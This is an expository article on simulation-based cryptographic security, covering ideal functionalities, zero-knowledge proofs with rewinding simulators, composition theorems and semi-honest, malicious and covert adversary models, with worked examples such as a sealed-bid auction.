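# Universal composability and real-versus-ideal simulation definitions of security

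## Defining security by comparison with a trusted party

In cryptography, a real-versus-ideal definition defines a protocol's security by comparing it with an imagined process in which a fully trusted party does the same job. The protocol is secure if anything an attacker can achieve against it, an attacker could also achieve in the imagined process. Cryptographers also call this approach the trusted-party paradigm or simulation-based security, the latter because the proofs construct an algorithm that simulates the attack inside the imagined process. They apply it to tasks as different as key exchange, electronic voting and joint computation on private databases. Ran Canetti introduced its best-known strict form, universal composability, in 2001. Its security guarantee is meant to hold whatever other protocols run at the same time.

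The idea goes back to a 1987 paper by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, which stated it very informally. Several groups then formalized it. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (2000) gave general definitions for many parties jointly computing a function of their private inputs. The reasons for defining security in this roundabout way are easiest to see in a particular task.

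### An auction without an auctioneer

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder hands an envelope to an auctioneer, who opens them all and announces the winner and the price. If the bidders cannot agree on anyone to trust with the envelopes, they can run a protocol instead. The protocol consists of a program for each bidder and the messages these programs exchange, and at the end every program outputs the winner and the price. Some bidders may cheat, possibly together. Cryptographers model the cheating as a single algorithm, the adversary, which controls the cheating bidders (the corrupted parties) and possibly the network. The remaining parties are honest and run their programs as written.

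An honest bidder wants several properties from such a protocol. Privacy means that her losing bid stays secret, apart from what the result reveals (once the winning price is public, everyone knows she bid less). Correctness means that the highest bid wins. Independence of inputs means that no rival can make his bid depend on hers, and fairness means that no rival can learn the result and then cut the connection before the others learn it. She might also want a guarantee that nobody can stall the auction. This is stronger than fairness, because an auction that fails for everyone at once is still fair.

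Independence is listed separately because privacy does not imply it. With some encryption schemes, a rival who intercepts an encrypted bid of $100 can turn it into a valid encrypted bid of $101 without learning the original amount.

### Why a list of properties is not enough

One could now define a secure auction as a protocol with all the properties on the list. The trouble is that nobody can tell when the list is complete. Canetti, in *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, gives an instructive case that uses commitments, the digital counterpart of sealed envelopes. A bidder publishes a commitment to her bid and opens it later. Cryptographers traditionally ask two things of a commitment: secrecy, meaning that it reveals nothing before the opening, and binding, meaning that its owner can open it to one value only. The natural auction protocol has every bidder publish a commitment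 and, after the deadline, open it. (Losing bids become public at that point, so this auction offers secrecy only up to the deadline.)

Torben Pedersen's commitment scheme uses two public elements, g and h, of a group of large prime order, a mathematical structure in which multiplying is easy and recovering an exponent is infeasible. To commit to a bid x, Alice picks a random number r and publishes c = g^x · h^r. To open the commitment, she reveals x and r, and anyone can check that they produce c. The factor h^r hides x perfectly, and Alice cannot open c to a second value unless she can recover an exponent.

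Without knowing x, a cheater multiplies c by g and publishes c′ = c · g = g^(x+1) · h^r as his own commitment. After Alice reveals x and r, he opens c′ with x + 1 and the same r, which passes the check. If Alice bid 100, he wins with 101, even though no one has violated secrecy or binding.

Cryptographers made the obvious repair by adding a requirement called non-malleability to the list, and they constructed commitment schemes that resist this attack. Canetti describes how the cheater can get around the repair by announcing that he uses a different scheme, in which one commits to a value by running Alice's scheme on that value minus one. He copies her commitment unchanged. When she opens it to x, the same opening counts under his scheme as an opening to x + 1. No sensible organiser would let bidders choose their own schemes, but two unrelated systems on an open network can use schemes related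 in this way without anyone noticing.

The properties are hard to define separately, as well as hard to list completely. The first half of Canetti's tutorial, which Rajsbaum published in *ACM SIGACT News Distributed Computing Column 23*, gives a small example. Two parties hold one bit each and want to know whether the bits differ. One party sends its bit to the other, who announces the answer. Secrecy holds trivially, since each party could work out the other's bit from the answer. The answer is also correct, in that it fits some bit the announcing party could have held. But because the announcing party sees the other bit first, it can choose the answer.

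The same tutorial has a coin-tossing example in which the missing property is even harder to name. Two parties want a shared random string. One picks a random s and sends the other r = f(s), where f is a permutation that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. r is perfectly uniform, and there are no private inputs to leak. But the first party knows s and the other cannot compute it, which may be disastrous if a later protocol uses r.

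Even correctness is hard to define on its own. Lindell (2017) argues in *How To Simulate It* that it is not enough for some input by the cheater to explain the result, because that input may be infeasible to find, or easy to find only for someone who already knows the honest party's input. The second problem arises in the Pedersen auction, where the cheater can name his own bid only after Alice has named hers.

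### Handing the bids to an honest auctioneer

The trusted-party paradigm replaces the list with a process. Imagine an auctioneer whom nobody can bribe, deceive about the rules or break into, and write down what this auctioneer does:

1. Accept one bid, in secret, from each bidder.
2. When all the bids are in, find the highest.
3. Send the winner's name and the price to every bidder.

This program is the ideal functionality, and it specifies the task. The imagined execution with the trusted party is the ideal world, and the execution of the actual protocol in the presence of the adversary is the real world. Corrupted bidders also take part in the ideal world, but there the adversary can only choose the bids they submit and read the result they receive.

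Every property on the bidders' list holds in the ideal world without anyone having to state it in the program. Losing bids stay private because the auctioneer sends out only the result. The result is correct because the auctioneer computes it. Bids are independent because the auctioneer receives them all before releasing any information, and the auction is fair because everyone hears the outcome. The cheater can't use the c · g trick because there is nothing to copy.

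The definition then carries these virtues over to the protocol. A protocol π securely realises a functionality F if, for every efficient adversary A that attacks π, there is an efficient adversary S in the ideal world such that

REAL(π, A) ≈ IDEAL(F, S).

Each side represents the honest parties' outputs together with the adversary's output from one execution. For the moment, the symbol ≈ means "looks the same as". The algorithm S is called the simulator, and cryptographers first used simulators for zero-knowledge proofs. S must reproduce the effect of the attack using only the powers available in the ideal world. If it succeeds, the attack did no damage beyond what the ideal world permits. The comparison includes the honest outputs because an adversary may learn nothing from an attack and still change the winner.

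The protocol also inherits the limits of the ideal world. An honest auctioneer cannot stop people from bidding money they do not have, or hide what the result implies. If two people bid and the winner pays the second-highest bid, the winner learns the loser's bid from the price, whatever protocol they use for that auction. Without an honest majority, which a two-party protocol with a cheater never has, fairness is generally impossible, so the ideal world has to be weakened. In Lindell's version, the adversary sees its result first and then decides whether the honest party gets one, which makes the loss of fairness explicit in the specification.

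### When two worlds look the same

To give ≈ a meaning, cryptographers introduce a distinguisher: an algorithm D that receives the result of one execution, without being told from which world it comes, and outputs 1 or 0. The advantage of D is the difference that the change of world makes to its behaviour:

Adv(D) = | Pr[D outputs 1 in the real world] − Pr[D outputs 1 in the ideal world] |.

An advantage of 0 means that D does no better than random guessing at telling the two worlds apart, and an advantage near 1 means that it tells them apart almost every time.

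Suppose Alice bids against one cheater in the Pedersen auction and draws her bid at random from the whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. The trusted auctioneer in the ideal world reads out all the bids at the end, so that the protocol does not fail merely for opening the losing ones. Let D output 1 if the cheater's bid is exactly one more than Alice's. In the real world, D always outputs 1. In the ideal world, the simulator must submit a bid before it learns anything about Alice's, so D outputs 1 with probability at most 1/1,000. The advantage of D is therefore at least 0.999 whatever the simulator does, and the protocol fails the definition even though the definition does not explicitly require independent bids.

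Most protocols would fail if D had unlimited time. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, explains this with pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. If a generator turns 100 random bits into 200, D can try all 2^100 seeds and check whether its string is among the outputs. A truly random 200-bit string almost never is, so this method distinguishes the output of any such generator from random strings. But it takes 2^100 steps, which makes it impractical.

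The definition therefore counts only efficient distinguishers, with efficiency measured against a security parameter n. This parameter, often the length of a key, is a number that the users of a scheme can raise to get more security. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. A function ε(n) is negligible if it eventually drops below the inverse of every polynomial, meaning that for every c > 0 there is a K such that ε(n) < n^(−c) for all n ≥ K. The function 2^(−n) is negligible. It lies below n^(−10) from n = 59 onwards, and for larger n it falls below n^(−100) as well. The function n^(−10) is not negligible. An attacker with polynomial time can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, and a polynomial times a negligible function is still negligible, so repetition cannot make a negligible chance of success non-negligible.

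Two families of results, with one member for each n, are computationally indistinguishable (usually written ≈) if every efficient distinguisher has only negligible advantage. This definition describes what happens as n grows, but not whether a particular value such as n = 128 is large enough. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway popularised an alternative, concrete security, which replaces "negligible" with a numerical advantage for a distinguisher with given resources. The user then decides what advantage to tolerate, where 0.9 is plainly bad and 2^(−40) is small.

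### What a definition does in cryptography

The purpose of this machinery is to define "secure" precisely, and Rogaway argues that such work changed cryptography more than any algorithm did. Before 1982, by his account, people proposed a scheme and waited to see whether anyone broke it. That year, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what an encryption scheme should achieve, gave a scheme, and proved that it met the definition if a certain computational problem was hard. The proofs depend on the definition, but Rogaway thinks definitions would be useful even without proofs, because they let people say what they want and notice when they don't have it.

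Rogaway's best evidence is a broken authenticated encryption scheme. Authenticated encryption should keep a message both secret and safe from forgery. Each goal had its own definition. There are several ways to combine the two, and not all of them work, but for years designers assumed that one simply did both. A definition of the combined goal appeared only around 2000. The US National Security Agency then released a scheme called dual counter mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day by his 2004 account, or in minutes according to Rogaway (2019), *An Obsession with Definitions*. Another team broke it independently. He attributes his success to knowing the definition, which the agency's designers apparently did not, rather than to any special skill in codebreaking.

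Definitions can be wrong. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, insists that people invent them to suit a community's needs and can judge them properly only afterwards, by the work they lead to. Popularity is a poor guide to their quality. A 2012 definition of encryption for messages too long to hold in memory caught on so quickly that a dozen entries in a 2014 design competition claimed to meet it. Rogaway and his colleagues later argued that it did not give the privacy people expected when a sender reuses a number that was supposed to be used once.

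Rogaway also had doubts about the trusted-party approach, though he called it probably the most important definitional work then under way. In an election, voters should be unable to prove to anyone how they voted, since a voter with a receipt can sell her vote or be bullied over it. Rogaway asked whether describing an ideal voting process is enough to determine if a protocol has this property, and he saw no reason to think that such descriptions capture every consideration that matters in a field. His objection seems right. Comparison with a trusted party makes it unnecessary to list every attack, but somebody still has to decide what the trusted party does and what the comparison takes into account.

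Rogaway ended the 2004 essay by guessing, without claiming particular evidence, that definitions could do for other parts of computer science what they had done for cryptography. One term that might be defined this way is "aligned", which people apply to an AI system that behaves as it should. It might mean that no efficient observer can tell the system from an ideal assistant, just as a secure auction is one that nobody can tell from an honest auctioneer. The auctioneer's program took three lines, but it is far from obvious what the assistant's would have to contain.

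## Simulators, from zero-knowledge proofs to secure computation

Cryptographers used simulators before they used trusted parties. In 1982, Goldwasser and Micali defined an encryption scheme as secure if an algorithm that doesn't see the ciphertext can work out anything an eavesdropper can work out from it, given only the length of the message and whatever the eavesdropper already knew. Lindell explains how to prove this by simulation. The algorithm generates a key, encrypts a string of zeros, runs the eavesdropper's program on the result and copies its answer. If the eavesdropper did noticeably better with the real ciphertext, one could use its program to tell encryptions of different messages apart, which a good scheme makes infeasible.

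Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff applied the idea to proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), work they first presented in 1985. A proof usually reveals more than the truth of the theorem. One of their examples is a Hamiltonian tour, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Showing such a tour proves that one exists, but it also reveals the route.

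### Learning nothing from a proof

In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages about a public statement x, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. If x is true and both follow the rules, the verifier should accept (completeness). If x is false, no prover should make an honest verifier accept, except with negligible probability (soundness).

Zero knowledge protects the prover, so its definition has to allow for a verifier that cheats by running some other program, V\*. The view of V\* is everything it sees: its inputs, its random bits and the messages it receives. The proof is zero-knowledge if for every efficient V\* there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every true x and every z,

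VIEW(V\*, x, z) ≈ S(x, z).

The string z, called the auxiliary input, represents any information V\* had beforehand. If S can produce what V\* would have seen without interacting with the prover, then V\* gained nothing from the interaction that it could not have computed alone. This lets cryptographers define "learning nothing" without first defining knowledge. S needs to succeed only when x is true, because the truth of x is the one thing the verifier should learn.

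### A proof that two graphs are the same

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that connect some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one produces the other. Renaming 1 as 2, 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 3, for example, turns the path 1–2–3–4 into the path 2–4–1–3. Someone who knows a relabelling that turns one large graph into another can prove that the two are isomorphic by publishing it, but then everyone else learns it too.

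For this problem, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave a zero-knowledge proof. The graphs G₀ and G₁ are public, and the prover knows a relabelling π that turns G₀ into G₁. One round has three messages:

1. The prover picks a random relabelling σ and sends the graph H = σ(G₀).
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result b, which is 0 or 1.
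3. The prover sends a relabelling τ that turns G_b into H. If b = 0, this is σ. If b = 1, it is σ∘π⁻¹, which first undoes π and then applies σ.

The verifier checks that τ(G_b) = H. An honest prover always passes.

If G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic, H can be a relabelled copy of at most one of them, so at least one value of b has no correct answer. The verifier tosses its coin only after receiving H, so it catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/2. A cheater can do no better than guess b in advance and send a copy of G_b, which works half the time. After k rounds with fresh random choices, the chance that a cheater passes every round is at most 2^(−k), which is less than one in a million for k = 20. This bound holds regardless of the prover's computing power.

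In each round the verifier sees a random relabelling from one of the graphs to H. If it had relabellings from both graphs to the same H, it could combine them to recover π, so the prover must never reuse an H.

### The rewinding simulator

None of this proves that the verifier learns nothing, and for that one has to build the simulator. An honest verifier would be easy to simulate: pick b and τ at random, set H = τ(G_b), and write the three messages down. But V\* may compute b from H by some complicated rule, in which case the simulator cannot choose b for it. What the simulator can do is run V\* on its own machine, as follows:

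1. Pick a random guess c, 0 or 1, and a random relabelling τ. Set H = τ(G_c).
2. Save the state of V\*, give it H, and read its reply b.
3. If b = c, give V\* the relabelling τ and go on to the next round. Otherwise restore V\* to the saved state and start the round again with new random choices.

Restoring the earlier state is called rewinding. Lindell compares it to restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine, which then continues with no trace of the discarded run.

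Because G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic, a random relabelling of G₀ has the same distribution as a random relabelling of G₁. H therefore contains no information about c, and b equals c with probability exactly 1/2, whatever rule V\* follows. Each round takes 1 · 1/2 + 2 · 1/4 + 3 · 1/8 + … = 2 tries on average, so k rounds take an average of 2k. A simulator that must stop by a fixed time can give up after n failures in a row, which happens with probability 2^(−n) in each round.

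The rounds that the simulator keeps have exactly the same distribution as real ones. H is a random copy of the graphs, b is V\*'s reply to H, and τ is a random relabelling that turns G_b into H. Even a distinguisher with unlimited time therefore has advantage 0. A recording of the conversation is also no evidence to anyone else, since the verifier could have made it up.

The simulator doesn't know π but still produces a conversation that the verifier accepts. This doesn't contradict soundness because, as Lindell explains, the simulator can rewind the verifier and a cheating prover cannot. A real prover interacts with a verifier on someone else's computer, so it can't undo the coin toss. The verifier could run the simulator on its own program at any time, which is the precise sense in which it could have produced its view alone.

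### What rewinding costs

Goldreich and colleagues also showed that if secure encryption exists, every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that someone can prove to an efficient checker by revealing the right secret. It is enough to construct a zero-knowledge proof for one problem, whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that neighbours always differ, because every other problem in NP can be translated into it.

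In each round the prover shuffles the three colours and commits to the colour of every vertex. The verifier chooses an edge, and the prover opens the commitments at its two ends. If the graph has no valid colouring, opening at least one of the edges would expose the prover. In a graph with E edges, a cheating prover therefore goes undetected through k · E rounds with probability below e^(−k). The simulator guesses which edge V\* will choose, commits to two different random colours at its ends and to zeros everywhere else, and rewinds V\* until the guess is right. This takes about E tries.

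The simulated view now differs from the real one inside the unopened commitments, so the two are only computationally indistinguishable. The simulator's running time also depends on the commitments. Lindell considers a verifier that can read the committed values and always chooses an edge other than the one the simulator prepared, so the simulator would never finish. A complete proof has to show that any such verifier would break the commitment scheme.

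Rewinding also becomes slow when the rounds run in parallel to save time. With k parallel rounds of the graph-isomorphism proof, the simulator has to guess k coins at once, which takes 2^k tries on average if V\* recomputes them from each new first message. One remedy, due to Goldreich and Ariel Kahan, is to make the verifier commit to all its questions at the start. The simulator sends commitments to dummy values, waits for V\* to reveal its questions, rewinds, and sends commitments prepared for those questions.

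A negligible difference of the kind cryptographers often ignore can still make this simulator's expected running time exponential. Suppose V\* reveals its questions with probability ε when it receives worthless commitments and with probability ε − μ when it receives prepared ones, where μ is negligible. The simulator reaches the second stage with probability ε and then needs about 1/(ε − μ) tries, so its expected number of tries there is ε/(ε − μ). This is close to 1 unless ε is tiny. But if μ = 2^(−n/2) and ε = μ + 2^(−n), the ratio is 2^(n/2) + 1, which is exponential. Goldreich and Kahan's simulator avoids the problem by estimating ε first and limiting the number of tries accordingly.

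### From proofs to private inputs

Zero-knowledge proofs are useful inside other protocols because they let a party prove that it followed the instructions without revealing its private input. In a general protocol, the parties also have their own inputs and outputs, so the simulator has more to do. According to Lindell, it must produce a convincing view, determine which input the adversary is effectively using, and make the view consistent with the output that the trusted party returns for that input.

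Manuel Blum's coin-tossing protocol illustrates the last task. Alice commits to a random bit b₁, Bob replies with a bit b₂, and Alice opens her commitment. The result is b₁ ⊕ b₂, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. In the ideal world, a trusted party tosses the coin and announces the result. If Bob is corrupted, the simulator plays Alice and must make the protocol produce the trusted party's result, even though the protocol would be useless if a real Alice could control the coin. The simulator again relies on rewinding Bob, which a real Alice cannot do. It commits to a fresh random bit each time until Bob's reply gives the required result. Bob cannot see b₁ inside the commitment, so this takes about two tries.

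It took several attempts to turn the informal trusted party of 1987 into a definition. Canetti describes three of them:

- Goldwasser and Leonid Levin made no explicit comparison with an ideal process. They defined the "legal" behaviour of an adversary, which amounts to what it could do in the ideal world, and called a protocol robust if a legal adversary can emulate any other. A secure protocol is robust and also computes the right result against legal adversaries.
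- Micali and Rogaway used the ideal process as motivation but added technical conditions of their own. They treated only deterministic functions and assumed perfectly private channels. They also defined what it means to use one protocol as a subroutine of another.
- Donald Beaver defined when one protocol is at least as secure as another, and then took the ideal process as the second protocol.

Canetti's 2000 definition follows Beaver's approach closely but lets the simulator rewind the adversary. Beaver, like Micali and Rogaway, had let the simulator run the adversary only once. Against adversaries with limited computing power, this restriction essentially ruled out zero-knowledge proofs as components of secure protocols. Researchers had accepted it because they thought secure protocols could not be safely combined without it. Canetti proved that they can be safely combined even when the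 simulator rewinds, provided only one subroutine runs at a time.

In *Simplified Universal Composability Framework*, Wikström credits Canetti with the first definition of security that is preserved under composition. Canetti himself acknowledges that Micali and Rogaway's definition already had this property in some settings, and claims priority only for the computational setting, where the adversary sees all the traffic but has limited computing power.

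### The definition in full

Let m parties with inputs x = (x₁, …, x_m) run a protocol π to compute a function f, which may involve random choices. As before, n is the security parameter and z is the adversary's auxiliary input. Each world produces a list of outputs:

REAL(π, A)(n, x, z) = (output of A, output of party 1, …, output of party m)

IDEAL(f, S)(n, x, z) = (output of S, output of party 1, …, output of party m)

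In the real world, honest parties output what π tells them to. A outputs anything it can compute from its view, and one may as well assume that it outputs the whole view. In the ideal world, S sees the inputs of the corrupted parties and may replace them before the trusted party computes f, making any random choices itself. Honest parties output their results unchanged, and S outputs whatever it likes. In both lists a blank symbol takes the place of each corrupted party's output. (Canetti assumes an honest majority, so his ideal world gives the adversary no option to abort.)

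The protocol is secure if, with A, S and D all efficient,

for every A there is an S such that for every D there is a negligible μ such that for all n, x and z:
| Pr[D(REAL) = 1] − Pr[D(IDEAL) = 1] | ≤ μ(n).

The order of these quantifiers lets S depend on A, whose attack it must imitate, but requires the same S to work for every input x. If S could depend on x, a protocol in which everyone publishes their inputs would count as secure, because for each x there is a simulator with the honest parties' inputs written into its code.

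The function μ must not depend on x either. Lindell shows that otherwise zero knowledge would become trivial for every statement in NP. The simulator could output nothing while n is below 2^|x|, where |x| is the length of x, and find the prover's secret by brute force once n is larger. For any fixed x, the failures at small n would not count.

Canetti observes that a simulator for a single universal adversary is enough to satisfy the condition "for every A". This adversary reads a program from z and runs it. Since z can be any string, it can contain the program of any adversary, so the same simulator works for all of them.

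S must also be about as efficient as A. Canetti's example uses a permutation g that is infeasible to invert. Alice holds x and Bob holds y, and they want to know g(x ⊕ y), where ⊕ now compares the strings bit by bit. Their protocol is to announce x and y. This looks insecure, because Bob learns x without having to invert g. But the protocol would count as secure if the definition allowed a simulator with unlimited time, which could invert g on the legitimate result and work out x from x ⊕ y and y.

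### Why the comparison has to be joint

Canetti shows that the definition cannot be simplified to check the adversary's output and the honest parties' outputs separately, even for an adversary that follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees. Suppose that Alice should output a secret random bit and Bob should output nothing. In the protocol, Alice tosses a coin to get her bit but also sends the bit to Bob, who has instructions to ignore it.

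If the adversary controls Bob, it outputs the bit it received. The simulator has no access to Alice's bit, because the trusted party gives Bob nothing, so it outputs a random bit of its own. Taken separately, everything matches. Alice's output is a fair coin in both worlds, and so is the adversary's. The pairs do not match:

| Alice's bit, adversary's bit | Real world | Ideal world |
|---|---|---|
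| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 when the bits agree. It always outputs 1 in the real world, but only half the time in the ideal world. Its advantage is therefore 1/2, and no other simulator can reduce it, since none can guess Alice's coin better than chance. The definition compares whole lists of outputs to catch correlations of this kind.

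Lindell shows that for deterministic functions and corrupted parties that follow the protocol, it is enough to check correctness and privacy separately. The distinguisher has the inputs and can compute the correct outputs itself, so receiving them along with the view gives it no new information. This reasoning fails for randomized functions, because evaluating the function again need not give the result that the simulator received.

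### Secure protocols as subroutines

A definition is much more useful if one can prove protocols secure piece by piece. Cryptographers do this in a hybrid world, where the parties exchange ordinary messages but can also call a trusted party for certain subtasks. Suppose that π securely computes g with the help of trusted parties for f₁, …, f_r, and that protocols ρ₁, …, ρ_r securely compute these functions. By the sequential composition theorem, replacing each call in π with a run of the corresponding ρ gives a protocol that securely computes g with no trusted party, provided that only one call is in progress at any time.

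This is useful when Alice and Bob toss many coins at once. If they used Blum's method on strings of ℓ bits, the simulator would need around 2^ℓ tries to match the trusted party's string. In the version Lindell analyses, Alice announces her string and proves in zero knowledge that it is the one she committed to, without opening the commitment. In the hybrid world, a trusted party checks her claim. When Bob is corrupted, the simulator plays both Alice and the trusted party that checks her claim, so it can announce whichever string gives the right result and confirm that it is the committed one, without rewinding. The theorem then allows an actual zero-knowledge protocol to replace the trusted party that checks Alice's claim.

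Canetti's proof splits the adversary into parts. In the simplest case, π makes one call, which ρ replaces, and an adversary A attacks the composed protocol. The part of A that runs during ρ is itself an adversary against ρ. It receives A's memory at the start of ρ as its auxiliary input, continues as A would, and outputs A's memory when ρ ends. Because ρ is secure, this adversary has a simulator.

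One can now build an adversary against π in the hybrid world. It runs A up to the call and passes A's memory to the simulator for ρ, which interacts with the trusted party and returns a simulated memory, from which A resumes. The simulated memory looks like a real one, and so does everything that follows. Since π is secure in the hybrid world, this new adversary has a simulator too, which completes the proof. The definition has to hold for every z because the memory of earlier protocols enters through z.

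The proof relies on the subroutine ending for all honest parties before the rest of the protocol continues, and security can fail otherwise. In Canetti's example, Carol should output Bob's input, and Bob should output Alice's. They first run a secure subroutine that delivers Bob's input to Carol, and then Alice sends hers to Bob. Suppose Alice finishes her part of the subroutine after one round, while Bob and Carol need several more. If she sends her input immediately, a corrupted Bob may be able to use it to influence what Carol receives, even though both parts of the protocol are secure. The theorem therefore requires all honest parties to leave a subroutine in the same round. Canetti stresses in his later tutorial that stand-alone security guarantees nothing once even two protocols run at the same time.

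## What the adversary is allowed to do

The stand-alone definition requires a simulator for every efficient adversary, so its strength depends on which adversaries it allows. Cryptographers must specify what corrupted parties may do and when the adversary must choose which parties to corrupt. These rules change the real world, but they also change what the simulator must produce and what it may do in the ideal world, so a more powerful adversary does not always make the definition stricter.

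### Parties that follow the protocol

A semi-honest adversary lets the parties it controls run their programs as written, then tries to learn whatever it can from their views. The simulator's task is easiest in this case because a semi-honest party uses the input it was given. The simulator can start from that input and the correct output, so it only has to produce a view that fits them and never needs to rewind.

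Oblivious transfer, a building block of many secure computations, is a good example. A sender holds two bits, b₀ and b₁, and a receiver chooses one. The receiver should learn that bit and nothing about the other, and the sender should not learn the choice. A classic protocol uses a permutation f that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret, the trapdoor, can invert:

1. The sender picks f together with its trapdoor and sends f.
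2. The receiver picks a random x and computes f(x). It also picks a random value y directly, so that it does not know which input f maps to y. It sends both values, with f(x) in the position of the bit it wants.
3. The sender inverts both values, derives one hard-to-guess bit from each result, and uses these two bits to mask b₀ and b₁.
4. The receiver knows x, so it can unmask the bit it chose.

The sender sees two random values, which are easy to simulate. To simulate the receiver's view, the simulator itself picks f, masks the chosen bit correctly and puts an arbitrary bit in the other position. The receiver cannot guess the second mask, so it cannot tell the simulated view from the real one.

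However, a receiver that computes both values as f(x₀) and f(x₁) learns both bits, and the sender cannot detect this. Semi-honest security gives no guarantee once a party deviates from the protocol, even slightly. It also makes some tasks trivial. A semi-honest prover can prove a statement in zero knowledge by asserting it, and a semi-honest party can commit to a value by keeping it private and announcing it later.

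Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, consider the semi-honest model suitable only where the parties essentially trust each other and worry about accidental leaks. The model also fits a party that behaves honestly throughout but whose records an attacker later obtains.

### Parties that do anything

A malicious adversary can make the parties it corrupts run any efficient program. The definition assumes nothing about motives, so a corrupted party could be a dishonest bidder, a hacked server or an AI model with unknown aims. The simulator has a harder task than in the semi-honest case, but it may replace the corrupted parties' inputs.

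A general method turns a protocol secure against semi-honest adversaries into one secure against malicious adversaries. The parties commit to their inputs, jointly generate committed random bits, and prove in zero knowledge that every message is the one the protocol prescribes. This would stop the receiver in the oblivious transfer from choosing y dishonestly. Aumann and Lindell pointed out that general constructions of this kind mostly showed what was possible and were seldom fast enough to use.

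### A protocol that is secure only against the stronger adversary

A protocol can withstand malicious parties and still fail against semi-honest ones. For example, suppose Alice holds a bit a and Bob holds a bit b. Bob should learn a ∧ b, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and Alice should learn nothing. In the protocol, Alice sends a to Bob, who computes the answer.

Suppose Bob is semi-honest and b = 0. The answer is 0 whatever Alice holds, so Bob learns nothing about a from it, but her message reveals a. The simulator must produce Alice's message from only b = 0 and the answer 0. If it writes 1 with probability p, a distinguisher that outputs the message bit has advantage p when a = 0 and 1 − p when a = 1. The same simulator must work for both inputs, and one of these numbers is at least 1/2, so the protocol is not secure.

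If Bob is malicious, the simulator submits 1 to the trusted party in place of his input, receives a ∧ 1 = a, and passes a to the adversary as Alice's message, so the simulation is perfect. If Alice is malicious, the simulator submits the bit she sends, and Bob's output is the same in both worlds. The protocol is therefore secure in the malicious model.

Under the malicious definition, the protocol gives a cheating Bob nothing extra, because he could also learn a in the ideal world by submitting 1. A semi-honest Bob has to submit his real input, so when b = 0 he learns nothing about a in the ideal world.

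Malicious security does not always imply semi-honest security. Hazay and Lindell (2010) published this anomaly in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* because they felt that too few cryptographers knew of it. They fix it by letting a semi-honest adversary change its input before the protocol starts. Aumann and Lindell call this adversary augmented semi-honest. The change helps the simulator as well as the attacker, since both can now change the input, and malicious security then implies semi-honest security.

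The repaired definition accepts the AND protocol, which may not be what the users want. If a = 1 means that Alice would like to meet Bob again, a Bob who isn't interested still learns whether she is interested. Anyone who wants to prevent this also has to prove security against ordinary semi-honest parties.

### Parties that cheat if they can get away with it

Many companies and governments would cheat in secret but could not risk being caught. Aumann and Lindell introduced covert adversaries in 2007 to model them, hoping for protocols nearly as efficient as those designed for semi-honest adversaries.

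Defining security against covert adversaries took some care, because two simpler definitions fail. The first protects only against adversaries whose messages look like an honest party's. But if a party should send a fair coin toss and sends 1 twice as often as 0, no single run gives the others any evidence of cheating. This definition also guarantees nothing against an adversary willing to risk exposure once in a million runs. The second requires the protocol to catch every cheating adversary with probability at least 1/2, which is impossible if the adversary cheats in only 1% of runs, since it can be caught in at most 1% of them.

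Aumann and Lindell therefore consider all efficient adversaries and tie the chance of detection to the chance of a successful cheat. A cheat succeeds if it achieves something that no simulator can reproduce in the ideal world. The deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1, links the two probabilities. In the simplest formulation, for every adversary there is a simulator such that, for every distinguisher D,

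Pr[the honest parties expose a cheat] ≥ ε · | Pr[D(IDEAL) = 1] − Pr[D(REAL) = 1] | − μ(n),

where μ is negligible. All honest parties must name the same culprit, since otherwise nobody could punish it, and they must almost never accuse an honest party.

This is called the failed-simulation formulation because the simulator may fail as long as the protocol catches enough of the cheating. In the two stricter formulations, the simulator has to succeed, but the ideal world includes an instruction to cheat. When the adversary uses it, the trusted party exposes the cheat with probability ε. Otherwise, it gives the adversary the honest parties' inputs and lets it choose their outputs. In the explicit-cheat formulation, the adversary gets those inputs even if the cheat is exposed, but in the strong version it does not.

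| Formulation | Can cheating depend on honest inputs? | What an exposed cheater may learn | Proven use as a subroutine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed simulation | Yes | Honest inputs | No |
| Explicit cheat | No | Honest inputs | Yes, one at a time |
| Strong explicit cheat | No | Nothing | Yes, one at a time |

The first column matters in a version of oblivious transfer where the sender encrypts its two values under separate keys and transfers the chosen key. A cheating sender can make one of the keys invalid. The receiver always detects this if it chose the invalid key and never does otherwise, so the sender can learn the receiver's choice by waiting to see whether it complains. The protocol still meets the failed-simulation formulation with ε = 1. It fails the explicit-cheat formulation, in which the adversary must decide to cheat before it learns anything and the receiver's choice cannot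 affect the chance of exposure.

One can separate the other two formulations by changing a protocol that meets the strong version so that every party that exposes a cheater then sends the cheater its own private input. This absurd protocol still meets the explicit-cheat formulation, but the strong version rules it out. As ε approaches 1, the strong version becomes equivalent to malicious security, with exposure treated as an abort.

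Aumann and Lindell's own two-party protocol meets the strong version. One party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of the circuit to be computed. The other has all but one of them opened, checks them and uses the remaining copy, so a single bad copy escapes with probability 1/ℓ. The protocol also splits each input bit into m random shares, to protect it during the transfer of inputs. The deterrence factor is

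ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

With ℓ = m = 3, this is 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2. With ℓ = m = 10, it is about 0.9. A deterrence factor of 1/2 requires only three copies instead of one, and with that factor an adversary that cheats in ten separate runs escapes detection every time with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

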